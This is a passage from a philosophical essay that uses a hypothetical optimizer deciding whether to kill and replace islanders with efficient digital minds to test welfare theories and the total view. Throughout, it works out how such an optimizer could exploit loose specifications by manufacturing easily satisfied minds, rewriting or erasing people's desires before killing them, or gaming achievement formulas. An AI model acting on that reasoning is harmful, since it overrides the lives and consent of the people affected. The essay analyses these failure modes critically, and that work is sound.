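Under differentialism, killing the islanders counts against replacing them, but not enough to make keeping them the better option. Only the debit view favours keeping them, however many new minds the island could support, because even a million perfectly satisfied minds would add nothing to the score. The disappointments in real lives make little difference to this result. If each islander had 0.2 units of frustrated desire a year, keeping them would score −1,000, still far better than the −5,000 for replacing them.

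The result depends on which beings already exist. Suppose someone else has created the thousand new minds, each of them wants its 50 years, and the island can't support everyone. Starving the new minds would now frustrate 50,000 units of desire, while starving the islanders would frustrate 5,000, so an optimizer with the debit view would starve the islanders. It would have had no reason to create the new minds itself, but once they exist, their frustrated desires count as debits like any others.

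The bottom row of the table also assumes that death frustrates a desire even if the person never finds out. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that antifrustrationism can count a premature death as bad for someone in this way because it allows things we never experience to be good or bad for us. Other desire theorists deny this. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (Forrester 2023) discusses a view on which satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is aware of it and still has the desire. If frustration works the same way, an islander who dies without warning has no frustrated desire, the bottom row becomes 0 against 0, and the optimizer has no reason to prefer either outcome.

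### McMahan's objections

McMahan considers the debit view untenable. He grants that it fits many cases of thirst. Bernard Williams called such desires conditional, because satisfying them matters only if the person is going to be alive. Someone who will die tonight has no reason to mind that she won't be able to quench tomorrow's thirst. A categorical desire, such as the desire to bring up a daughter, gives a person a reason to stay alive so that she can satisfy it. Singer drew his general conclusion from a conditional desire, where it is most plausible that satisfaction only removes a lack. (Even there McMahan has doubts. He has played squash and tennis for years and reports that a drink can be intensely pleasurable to someone dehydrated enough.)

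Everyone starts life with no desires. Babies acquire conditional desires, and categorical ones develop only as they mature, so every categorical desire an adult has was once new. If satisfying a new desire only cancels the debit that its arrival created, nobody has ever gained by satisfying one. A life could be bad or neutral at times, but never good. No life could then be worth living, since everyone has some desires that stay frustrated.

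Singer might reply that new desires are good for us when they serve broader desires we already have, such as the desire to have a good life. McMahan answers that this leaves the theory without content. On the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires one already has, so one would have no reason to want new desires that might be frustrated. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that people who can gratify every whim without effort lose an essential ingredient of happiness. If Russell is right, an unsatisfied desire is not always a privation, because striving to satisfy it can be part of what makes a life go well.

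A theory on which no life can be good, and nearly every life is somewhat bad, leads to antinatalism, the view that creating people is wrong. Singer had already recognized this implication. On the debit view, even a child who satisfies almost all her desires leaves a small debit, so he concluded that "it would have been better if none of us had been born!" To test this conclusion, he described a Peopled Universe, whose several billion inhabitants love, work, make art on a par with Mozart's and relieve most suffering, but die with some desires unfulfilled. The debit view ranks this below a universe that never contains any sentient life. Singer found it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, but he admitted that a preference utilitarian could deny this and attribute our reluctance to agree with the debit view to an evolved instinct to reproduce.

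Singer has suggested two repairs, but on the island each of them favors replacement again. One, which Hemmerich finds in the 1993 edition, sets a baseline *L*. Welfare is *L* minus the strength of the frustrated desires, so a life counts as worth living if its frustrations stay below *L*. Hemmerich objects that the baseline is ad hoc, since nothing in the theory makes a life go well, and Singer conceded this. The baseline also gives every satisfied new mind a positive score of *L* a year. In the cheap version, keeping the islanders would then score 5,000 × *L*, and replacing them would score 50,000 × *L* − 5,000, so replacement wins if *L* is more than one-ninth of a unit a year.

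The other repair, in the 2011 edition, adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Singer suggests that pleasure, and perhaps love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, may have this value, which would mean that creating people can be good despite their frustrated desires. He acknowledges that it is hard to say what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

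McMahan turns that admission into a dilemma. If desire-independent value can outweigh frustrated desires, then the value in enough new lives can outweigh an existing person's frustrated desire to live, and persons are replaceable, at least when many new people replace one. If it cannot, desires have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of the other value makes up for any frustrated desire. Persons are then irreplaceable, but creating a child is wrong, because every child will have some frustrated desires.

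A large but finite weight on desires doesn't escape the dilemma. Suppose that each year of life on the island contains one unit of independent value for an islander and one or two for a new mind, and that a unit of frustrated desire counts *k* times as much as a unit of this value. If new minds get one unit a year, replacing the islanders gains 50,000 units of independent value, loses 5,000, and frustrates desires worth 5,000 × *k*. The islanders are then safe if *k* is above 9. If new minds get two units a year, *k* must be above 19. A weight of 20 would protect the islanders in both cases. But with that weight, someone could have a child with 80 units of independent value in her life, as much as an islander has, only if the child's frustrated desires came to less than 4 units in 80 years. More efficient new minds would require a higher weight, which would limit having children even more.

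Singer had already accepted part of this in the National Humanities Center discussion, where the bioethicist Leslie Francis argued that, for a utilitarian, greater credits must be able to override a debit. Singer agreed, and said he had meant only that creating someone with an equally good life does not balance the debit of killing a person who wants to live. He said this doesn't rule out that killing someone to replace them with a being whose life is much better is sometimes justifiable. His view could therefore still permit replacing the islanders in the better version, and also in the cheap version if ten good lives can provide the credits that one can't.

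(Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian. McMahan thinks that this makes no difference to what he can consistently say about replacement, because the population view decides the matter. His own protection for persons relies on constraints against killing.)

### Fehige's antifrustrationism

The objection that no life can be positively good has force only against someone who thinks that some lives are, and the German philosopher Christoph Fehige accepts that none are. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that having a satisfied preference and not having that preference are equally good, other things being equal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Singer's debit view includes the same claim, but Singer, unlike Fehige, added another source of value to avoid its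 consequences. According to Hemmerich, Fehige agrees that a life with even one unsatisfied preference is not worth living.

This makes Fehige's position the more stable of the two, and the firmer barrier to replacement. An optimizer that follows it has no reason to create new minds, however efficient they are, but it may have a reason to empty the island. If each person accumulates 0.2 units of frustrated desire per year, a stable population of 100 accumulates 20 units a year, and after 250 years the total exceeds the 5,000 units that killing everyone now would cause. By this measure, it would be better still for the islanders to live out their lives and have no children, unless they want children badly enough. So antifrustrationism protects the people now alive from being replaced without protecting humanity from extinction.

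Hemmerich's other objections to the view concern people who are already alive. He describes Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Under antifrustrationism, she is as well off as anyone could be because she has no frustrated desires. The same is true under proportionalism because all of her desires are satisfied. Under totalism and differentialism, her welfare is low because she wants so little. These two rules are more believable in Anna's case, but they also count every new satisfied desire as a gain, which an optimizer can exploit very easily.

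### Wanting fourteen stars to exist

If satisfied desires are good, an efficient optimizer will make minds that want things they are certain to get. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and one that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. They consider this a more straightforward route to super-beneficiaries than engineered pleasure, because a system can have preferences in the sense that it has goals that help explain its behaviour. One can attribute such preferences to a machine without settling whether it is conscious, so someone who doubts that the new minds can feel anything might still have to grant them welfare on a desire theory.

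Suppose a mind whose only desire is the one about stars needs a hundredth of a resource unit a year, and that desire has a strength of 1. The island could run 100,000 of these minds, and over 50 years they would have 5 million units of satisfied desire, a hundred times as much as the new minds in the cheap version. Under proportionalism, each of them would also have the highest possible welfare, and any islander with an unmet wish would have less.

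Many desire theorists would say that such desires don't count, and they have proposed filters to exclude them. Some filters exclude malicious desires, or unreasonable ones such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on a lawn. Others require that the person endorse the desire, perhaps by wanting to have it, or that it come with feelings such as joy when things go well and stress when they don't. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a designer could build minds that pass these filters. People want love, knowledge, company and achievement, and nobody calls these desires unreasonable. Virtual reality could use few resources to supply close analogues of all of them to minds that endorse the desires and have the right feelings about them. The filters would rule out the mind that cares only about stars. A more humanlike mind would need more resources, but not necessarily as many as a person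 uses.

Hemmerich shows how hard it is to exclude easy desires, even among humans. He calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when someone forms it, like an adult's desire to live past the age of five. Theories that count only well-informed desires, as Singer's did, would keep this desire because full information wouldn't remove it. So would theories that count only desires about the person's own life. Requiring people to be able to give a reason for what they want wouldn't exclude all such desires either. Hemmerich says that at school he wanted the equation *e*^(*iπ*) + 1 = 0 to be true because it would be beautiful.

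Adding a rule that excludes easy desires does not help either. Hemmerich imagines Eve, who longs to see her friend Florence. In one case they arrange to have coffee. In another they are unknowingly in the same train carriage and will almost certainly meet when they get off. If the rule excluded desires that will come true without anyone's effort, the meeting would be good for Eve in the first case but not in the second. If it instead excluded desires for anything almost certain to happen, she would gain nothing from either meeting.

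Hemmerich's last example is Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70, then past 65, then past 60. She has these desires without feeling grateful or glad that she has lived so long. If each satisfied desire is a gain, her life improves every time. Hemmerich finds this absurd, and I think most readers would. But on this view, an optimizer could raise the islanders' welfare without replacing anybody by giving each of them a long list of such desires. That wouldn't keep them safe for long, since new minds could have such lists too, and whether to replace the islanders would then depend on how many desires a unit of resources can sustain in each kind of mind.

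### Comparing the strength of desires

All of these sums assume that the optimizer can compare how strongly different beings want things. In the standard theory of choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, if a utility function *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. If staying alive has a utility of 1 for an islander and dying has 0, one could just as correctly write 1,000 and 0. Her choices show how much she wants to live compared with the other things she wants, but not compared with what another mind wants.

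The designers of the specification therefore have to choose a common scale, and on the island this choice can decide the outcome. One option is to give every agent an equal say, for instance by setting each one's best prospect to 1 and its worst to 0. No mind can then dominate by wanting things with superhuman intensity, but a thousand new minds still outvote a hundred people. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Equal-say methods leave out the emotional force of a desire, which is part of how people judge the strength of their own and others' desires.

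A scale that accounted for complexity or emotion could favour the islanders. If one islander's desires counted more than ten times as much as a new mind's, she would be safe in the cheap version, even under totalism. But minds with richer psychologies than ours would then count for more than we do. Another approach sets the weights by bargaining power. This would protect people only while they had something to bargain with, and Shulman and Bostrom think it comes perilously close to "might makes right". The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best social ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights.

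### Changing what people want

An optimizer could replace the islanders' desires instead of the islanders themselves. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug. Every morning you would wake with a very strong desire for an injection, which would be neither pleasant nor painful, and you would always have enough of the drug to satisfy the desire at once. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction would greatly improve your life, which hardly anyone believes. On the island, a strong enough craving could make one islander worth as much as ten new minds, as electrodes could under hedonism.

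Parfit's remedy is to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Someone who compares a life of satisfied drug cravings with a life without them will probably prefer the second, however many local desires the drug would let her satisfy. This deals with the addiction, but not with every easily satisfied desire, since wanting to live past the age of five is also a global desire. An optimizer could also change the addict's global desires so that she looks back on her life and wouldn't have wanted any other.

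St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married to Sam, loves his friends and family, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him lose interest in all of them and spend his days reading about science, with great satisfaction. By assumption, his lifetime total of desire satisfaction would rise even after subtracting the loss from the desires he gives up, and nobody would be deceiving him. A theory that counts only the total implies that the pill is better for him, even if the thought of taking it appals him. St. Jules argues that it would be worse for him, because the attitudes that favour the pill would exist only if he took it.

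The case has the same structure as replacing people, except that new desires replace old ones. McMahan thinks new desires improve a person's life only if she keeps a high degree of psychological continuity. That condition counts against a pill that transforms Arneson overnight, but less clearly against an optimizer that makes the same change over ten years.

The debit view gives no reason to create new desires for their own sake, but it can favor removing existing ones. In another of Hemmerich's cases, a prisoner named Beth strongly wants to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, which would probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove the desire. Under antifrustrationism, losing an unsatisfied desire is as good as satisfying it, so she should take the pill, which is more certain to work. An optimizer could apply the same reasoning to the wish to live. Killing the islanders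 today would frustrate 5,000 units of desire. If the optimizer first removed their wish to live, and every plan that depends on being alive, it could kill them painlessly and frustrate almost nothing. The islanders would object to the treatment beforehand, but the optimizer could remove that objection too.

To close this gap, the specification has to count the desires that the islanders have now, or would have had without the interference, and must not let manufactured desires outweigh them. St. Jules calls theories of this kind preference-affecting, meaning that satisfying preferences is good but creating satisfied ones is neutral. Such a theory would condemn Arneson's pill, the removal of the wish to live, and replacement itself, which St. Jules regards as a more extreme form of the same manipulation. It faces an objection close to the one McMahan raised against the debit view. If a child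 grows up to love music only because of her teacher, a theory that is strictly neutral about new preferences can't count that love as a gain for her. A mixed theory could give new desires some weight, but then a large enough gain in satisfaction would justify both the pill and the killing.

### Wanting humanity to continue

Some islanders may care less about their own survival than about whether there will be people in a thousand years. Whether frustrating this desire makes them worse off depends on which desires count towards welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. The Unrestricted Theory counts all desires, so it implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and turns to the Success Theory, which counts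 only desires about one's own life.

Under the Unrestricted Theory, replacing the last humans would frustrate any desire that humanity continue. But under totalism, this desire would change the result only if it were as extreme as the fear that could save the islanders under hedonism. In the cheap version, each islander's desire would need a strength of more than 450. New minds could also have desires about the wider world, including a desire that humanity not continue.

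The Success Theory leaves out the desire for the stranger's recovery and, for the same reason, a mind's desire that fourteen stars exist. But it also leaves out most of what an islander might want for future generations, though some of her desires would be hard to classify. If she has spent twenty years building a school, she may want her work not to have been wasted. That desire is about her own life, even though later generations will determine whether it is fulfilled. On the view Forrester discusses, fulfilling even this desire could not benefit her after her death, because she would not be there to know that the school was still open.

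## Objective-list theories and human flourishing

An objective-list theory counts goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement as part of welfare in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates their appeal with a soul waiting in heaven to be born. The soul can choose eighty years of fulfilling human life, or it can live as a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. A list theory can explain why, since an oyster never knows, loves or achieves anything.

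Like the oyster, hedonium that felt pleasure but had no memory or language would have at most one of the goods on a typical list. A mind that only wants fourteen stars to exist might have none. So we might expect an objective-list theory to protect the islanders from replacement. A simple circuit might produce pleasure, but understanding physics or bringing up a daughter seems to take a whole mind and many years. An optimizer also can't supply these goods just by adjusting how a mind feels. Someone plugged into Robert Nozick's experience machine seems to herself to be writing a great novel, but no novel exists, so she lacks one of the goods on any list that includes achievement.

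Perfectionism explains that items belong on the list because they develop or exercise the nature of the being who has them. Aristotle argued that a being's good lies in performing its characteristic activity well, and that for humans this activity is reasoning. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, treats the view as an account of why certain things are good for people rather than a rival list of goods. A list theorist need not accept this explanation, and may hold that friendship and knowledge each improve a life in their own way.

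### Knowledge, virtue, friendship and autonomy in digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that most of the items usually included on objective lists can take extreme forms, and that digital minds could have them to a far greater extent than people. Superintelligent machines could develop intellectual virtues beyond the human range. A copy of a trained mind would also have, from its first moment, mathematical knowledge that an islander may spend twenty years acquiring. Theories of welfare concern how well each life goes, so each of a thousand minds is better off for knowing the same theorem, even if the thousandth copy adds nothing to the world's stock of knowledge.

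Moral virtue may be even easier to supply. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right, whereas Shulman and Bostrom write that every adult human "winds up with a foul record of infractions". People don't choose their genes or upbringing, so anyone who denies a mind credit for virtue that a designer installed would have to explain which origins of a good character disqualify it.

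Friendship looks harder, though Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction, which a designer could reassemble in a more efficient form. Digital minds could then sustain more and deeper friendships, for longer. The number of possible friendships also grows faster than the population. A hundred islanders form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand new minds form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Hurka's *Value and Friendship* (2006) makes friendship more demanding by treating it as a higher-level good, made up of appropriate attitudes to other goods and evils in a friend's life. On this account, two minds can't be friends unless each has a life that the other can care about.

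Many lists also include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. A digital mind could know more about its options than an islander and spend more subjective time thinking about them. But it is unclear whether a mind can live its own life if someone else designed its values. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer new minds' preferences so that the minds consent to an arrangement. If autonomy requires values that nobody selected, an optimizer could leave part of each mind's character to chance.

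### Measuring achievement

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Shulman and Bostrom rely on a more exact account from *Games and the Good*. They credit it to Hurka and Tasioulas, but it is Hurka's. The two each wrote half of the paper, and Tasioulas rejects this formal way of valuing achievement.

Hurka notes that tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, and that building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. He thinks the difference lies largely in difficulty, much of which comes from having to reach many goals as means to others. In his model, each goal that someone reaches without luck has 1 unit of value, plus 1 for every other goal reached as a means to it. If someone reaches a main goal through two middle goals, and each of those through two small ones,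 the small goals have 1 unit each, the middle goals 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would have only 7. Hurka measures the value of knowledge in the same way, with explanation in place of means and ends. Knowing a law, two principles it explains and two facts explained by each principle has 17 units of value, while knowing the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches has 7.

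Shulman and Bostrom infer that there could be digital "super-achievers", whose motivation and attention never lapse. Hurka calls his model artificial but illustrative. An optimizer would need some formula, though, so suppose it uses Hurka's. Suppose also that every being on the island reaches one goal a year and that each goal is a means to the next. A plan with *n* goals then has a value of *n*(*n* + 1)/2. An islander who lives to 80 scores 3,240, one who dies at 30 scores 465, and a new mind that lives for 50 years scores 1,275. Keeping the islanders gives 324,000 units, and replacing them gives 1,321,500.

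The islanders do better here than in the original case, because one long plan is worth more than several short ones. But this also favours a single mind with a very long plan. One mind running a thousand times faster than the others, using the island's whole supply, could complete a plan with 50,000 goals. Its score would be about 1.25 billion, nearly a thousand times the combined score of the thousand new minds.

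Achievement also makes an early death worse, because an unfinished goal has no value in Hurka's model. Someone who dies just before reaching the last of her seven goals has 10 units instead of 17. Yet even if death cancelled all the good in the islanders' past thirty years, the extra loss would be 3,000 units of welfare, while replacement in the cheap version has a net gain of 45,000. The optimizer might also avoid this loss. Hurka discusses Parfit's example of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death, and its survival depends crucially on his efforts, his life has gone better. An optimizer could therefore kill the woman who is building a school and finish it itself, as long as the school's success still depended on what she had done.

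Hurka adds that an achievement is better if its goal is good in itself, which is why he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. A very capable optimizer would have difficulty providing achievements with such goals. In a utopia where pushing a button produces food, people could still go through the steps of farming, but they would not be feeding anyone who would otherwise go hungry. To provide this sort of achievement, the agent that runs the island's farms would have to leave some useful work for the islanders or their successors to do.

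### The cheapest thing that fits each definition

An optimizer given a list needs a definition of each item, and will produce whatever meets the definition with the fewest resources. If knowledge is any true and justified belief, the optimizer can fill minds with the number of grains of sand on every beach. Rewarding explanation does not prevent such trivial knowledge, because a mind could learn one rule of addition and then a million sums that the rule explains.

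Hurka's formula for achievement has a similar loophole. Seven goals in a single chain, each a means to the next, score 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. The branching plan scores only 17, although it probably takes more skill. An optimizer could also exploit a direct measure of difficulty. Hurka allows that tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone with a disability, so the optimizer could create minds that find everything hard and have them tie shoelaces. If virtue means never doing wrong, a mind that lives for one afternoon and meets no temptation counts as perfectly virtuous.

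Better definitions avoid some of these results. Hurka suggests denying significant value to achievements whose subordinate goals are all of the same repetitive type, and giving extra value to explanations that cover different types of fact. In the other half of the paper, according to its abstract, Tasioulas defends a relational conception of achievement and takes play to be the main good in games. A specification based on his view would not reward a chain of steps just for being long. But digital minds might play and also carry out varied and worthwhile projects, so better definitions would make the islanders' successors more admirable.

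An objective-list theory might even permit replacing existing beings with successors that feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems plausibly have welfare on leading theories, including objective-list theories. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies that the leading versions of these theories do not imply this. A designer could exclude unfeeling successors by adopting a hybrid theory, on which knowledge or friendship benefits someone only if she enjoys or wants it. The optimizer would then have to add enjoyment to each mind, and earlier sections described several ways it might do so with few resources.

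### Shared history and particular people

Love for one person does not seem to transfer to anyone else who has the right qualities. A widow does not get her husband back by meeting a man who is equally kind and funny, or more so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on friendship describes a special concern that each friend has for the other as the person she is. Close friends also usually come to know each other through years of doing things together, and an optimizer can't create that shared history for a replacement.

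But it can wait for one. Suppose that all welfare on the island comes from friendship, and that a friendship is worth nothing until it has lasted twenty years. The new minds would get no welfare for twenty years and 1 unit a year for the other thirty, for a total of 30,000. The islanders, if they have known each other all their lives, would still have 5,000. In the cheap version, the islanders would come out ahead only if a friendship had to last about 47 years before it counted, and by that standard none of their own friendships would count yet. Copying a pair of old friends might avoid the wait, though a strict definition could exclude the copies because they would remember a past that only the originals lived through.

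The 5,000 units that replacement destroys already include the benefit these two people get from their friendship. A defender of the islanders might still say that what matters is that these two stay together, and that no number of other friendships makes up for separating them. This further claim is about comparing lives or about the value of particular things.

Hurka argues that a theory on which we should promote value can allow for friendship if the goods in a friend's life have agent-relative value, so that they count for more than similar goods in a stranger's life. This could explain why one islander should save another before saving a new mind. The optimizer has no such reason to favor the islanders unless it is also their friend. Its designers could make it partial to them by applying a multiplier to their welfare, but the multiplier would have to be as high as the one for Mill's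 higher pleasures.

### Whose nature sets the standard

Perfectionism may look safer than a plain list because it ties a being's welfare to the nature of its kind. On one version, every being fares well by exercising the capacities of its kind. Shulman and Bostrom see no obstacle to applying this to digital minds. A digital mind could have a telos, an essential nature or purpose, which might come from its creator's intentions or from the process that shaped it. They are less sure what radically superhuman flourishing would be. If nobody can do better than to realize their nature fully, a new mind can't have twice the welfare of a flourishing islander, and the better version of the worked case is impossible.

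A designer could still create beings that flourish easily, and could make flourishing even easier by giving them natures that take little to realize. A mind whose purpose is to count blades of grass would flourish by counting them. Desire theorists face the same problem with beings designed to have easily satisfied desires. A perfectionist who lets creators assign purposes can't dismiss the grass-counter's purpose as unreasonable without appealing to some other standard.

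That standard might be human nature. If new minds could fare well only by living as humans do, but were unable to, replacing the islanders would lose 5,000 units and gain nothing. But by that standard, a cat's life would also contain almost no welfare, even if it went very well for a cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that one account of welfare applies to every being whose life can go well or badly.

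A human standard of flourishing can also apply to some digital minds. An exact emulation of a human brain could reason, love and plan as the original did. Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle of substrate non-discrimination, on which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Even if a designer rejected this principle and counted only biological humans, the optimizer could still replace the islanders if it could raise people who needed less food and space or who developed their capacities more fully. Two hundred people who needed 5 units of resources each and had the islanders' level of welfare would have 10,000 units of welfare over the 50 years.

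### Two senses of autonomy

An optimizer treats autonomy on a list as one more good to produce, so listing it doesn't rule out killing someone, even though killing her ends her control over her own life. If a year of autonomous life is worth 1 unit, the totals are the same as in the cheap version. Giving autonomy more weight raises both totals in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. The optimizer would also interfere with islanders it kept alive. It would force a fisherman to study chemistry if the knowledge he gained were worth more than the autonomy he lost.

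Autonomy can also be a claim each person has against others that they not kill her or take over her life without her consent. Respecting this claim does not require producing as many people with such claims as possible, just as respecting property does not require producing as many owners as possible. The optimizer would have to leave the islanders alone even if killing them would allow ten times as many autonomous lives.

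A claim of this kind is not part of a theory of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories have no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) goes further and argues that a being can be autonomous without having any welfare, and that its autonomy can still give it moral standing. The new minds would therefore have the same claim once they existed.

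### Variety and balance within a life

A list could require each life to contain all the goods. This would rule out minds that only know things or only have friends, and each new mind would probably take more resources to create, because a full life requires more faculties. The worked case shows how large that increase would have to be to favor keeping the islanders, which yields 5,000 units in every row.

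| Resource units a year per new mind | New minds the island supports | Total if each has welfare 1 a year | Total if each has welfare 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 | 83 | 4,150 | 8,300 |
| 25 | 40 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The islanders would be safe from replacement by digital minds that fare as well as they do only if a full digital life used more than 10 units a year. If the minds fared twice as well, the figure would have to be more than 20. Nobody knows how many units a full digital life would need. At Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 to one, a basic digital mind would need about 0.08 units a year. A hundred times that is 8.3, which is still below 10.

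A balance requirement may also lower the islanders' own score. Suppose that welfare is the product of five goods, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a serious lack of any one of them spoils a life. An islander with 0.8 of every good has a welfare of about 0.33 a year. A new mind designed to have all five in full has a welfare of 1, and an optimizer would replace the islanders with such minds even if each needed 30 units a year, three times as much as a person. Real lives tend to be uneven, so a rule that penalizes unevenness favours beings that someone has designed to meet it. (Variety between lives, which Shiller discusses together with human imperfection, is a feature of populations and needs a different kind of rule.)

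### When a list blocks replacement

If the optimizer adds up welfare, an objective list blocks replacement only when new lives would produce less welfare per unit of resources than existing ones. Suppose an islander uses 10 resource units a year and has a welfare of 1 a year, while a new mind uses *c* units and has a welfare of *w*. The islanders are safe if *c* is greater than 10 × *w*. A list can make *c* high by including goods that require a large mind or a body. It can make *w* low by including goods that new minds can't have, or would have for only a small part of their lives. The islanders' safety also depends on engineering, because a design that needs fewer resources for the same welfare could put them in danger without any change to the list.

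To protect the islanders however few resources new minds required, the designers would need something besides a theory of welfare. They could deny that any number of new friendships makes up for ending an old one, which is a claim about how to compare outcomes. They could count only the welfare of human beings, or of these human beings, which is a claim about whose welfare matters. Or they could give each islander a right not to be killed or controlled by the optimizer, which is a constraint on its actions. A hedonist could adopt any of these measures too.

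## The total view and its usual defences

Under most versions of the three theories of welfare, replacing the islanders came out ahead once the optimizer added welfare up across beings. Adding it up in this way is the total view, which gives an outcome the value

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Each *w* is the lifetime welfare of one being, and the sum covers every being who ever lives. The outcome with the larger *V* is better.

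The total view ranks outcomes but does not by itself determine which acts are right. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defines traditional utilitarianism as the theory that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater sum of welfare. An optimizer that uses the total view always acts rightly according to this theory.

### The condition for replacement

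Let *P* be all the welfare that anyone has had so far, and *E* the future welfare of everyone whom the optimizer's choice doesn't affect. Let *R* be the welfare that the existing beings have left, and *N* the welfare of the beings who would take their place. *T* is the cost of the transition, including fear, grief and the welfare lost by spending resources on building new minds. Keeping the existing beings gives a total of *P* + *E* + *R*, and replacing them gives *P* + *E* + *N* − *T*. Since *P* and *E* appear in both totals, replacement is better when

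*N* − *T* > *R*

In the cheap version, *N* is 50,000 and *R* is 5,000, so replacement is better unless the transition reduces welfare by 45,000 units or more. In the better version, that threshold is 95,000 units.

If the new minds need fewer resources, they could be much worse off than the islanders and still have more welfare in total. With a welfare of only 0.2 a year, each would have 10 units in its whole life, against 80 for an islander who lives to the end, but together they would still have 10,000. They lose their advantage only when their welfare falls to 0.1 a year.

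This is a small case of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) quotes it as the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit was comparing possible populations, whereas the optimizer on the island kills people to get from one population to the other.

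The same arithmetic applies among humans. If one islander needed 20 units a year to be as happy as her neighbours are with 10, the optimizer would do better to replace her with two ordinary people. Critics of the total view extend this to rich countries, whose inhabitants consume far more than people in poor countries and are only a little happier. Defenders usually answer that rich countries also produce much of the world's surplus food and new technology, so killing their inhabitants would make everyone else poorer. But this is a reason to spare people only if their work is needed, and the optimizer already runs the island's farms and workshops without them.

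A utilitarian can also object that killing and creating are separate acts. Killing a happy person lowers the total and creating one raises it, so the best course is to create without killing. That is correct wherever there is room for both, but the islanders use the island's whole supply. Finding more resources elsewhere wouldn't change this. If the optimizer controlled an entire galaxy, the island would still produce 45,000 more units of welfare with new minds on it than with people. The gain would be a minute fraction of the galaxy's total, but the total view gives no reason to forgo it. (Setting aside a share for existing people is a compromise with other values.)

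### Replacement compared with elimination

Knutsson describes two cases that test traditional utilitarianism. In Suboptimal Earth, someone has the power to wipe out humanity, or every sentient creature on the planet, and put genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines in their place. This would make the future sum of welfare greater, though possibly only slightly. Suboptimal Paradise offers the same choice in a world that no longer contains any suffering, so nobody can excuse the killing by saying that the existing lives were bad. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing everyone is right in both cases. On the island, if the transition itself caused no loss of welfare, new minds with a total of 5,001 units would be enough to justify the replacement.

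Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, a rival theory which holds that we should only minimize suffering, or more broadly negative welfare. The best-known objection is that it would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so, since the dead don't suffer. This would be required even in a paradise with only one mild pain left in it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against his own theory, on which no good can make up for certain evils, and R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958 against negative utilitarianism. Many philosophers have since treated it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, or something like it.

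To compare the two theories on the island, suppose each islander has 2 units of good and 1 of suffering a year, for a welfare of 1. New minds might have the same mixture, or the same good without the suffering.

| Outcome | Good minus suffering | Suffering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the islanders | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kill them and create nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Replace them with minds that suffer as they do | 50,000 | 50,000 |
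| Replace them with minds that never suffer | 100,000 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian wants the figures in the first column to be as high as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants those in the other to be as low as possible. The negative utilitarian would most like to empty the island, would next prefer to keep the islanders, and would least like to replace them with a thousand minds that suffer as much as they do. The traditional utilitarian ranks these outcomes in the opposite order. Both favour replacing the islanders with minds that never suffer, although the negative utilitarian would be just as satisfied with an empty island.

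Knutsson thinks the killings that traditional utilitarianism recommends are harder to accept. People are most willing to condone killing when it prevents something worse, such as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder, or a vet puts down an animal in agony. Bringing more happiness into the world does not seem a serious enough reason to kill. A traditional utilitarian can reply that losing 50,000 units of possible welfare is the greater evil, but nobody suffers that loss if the new minds never exist.

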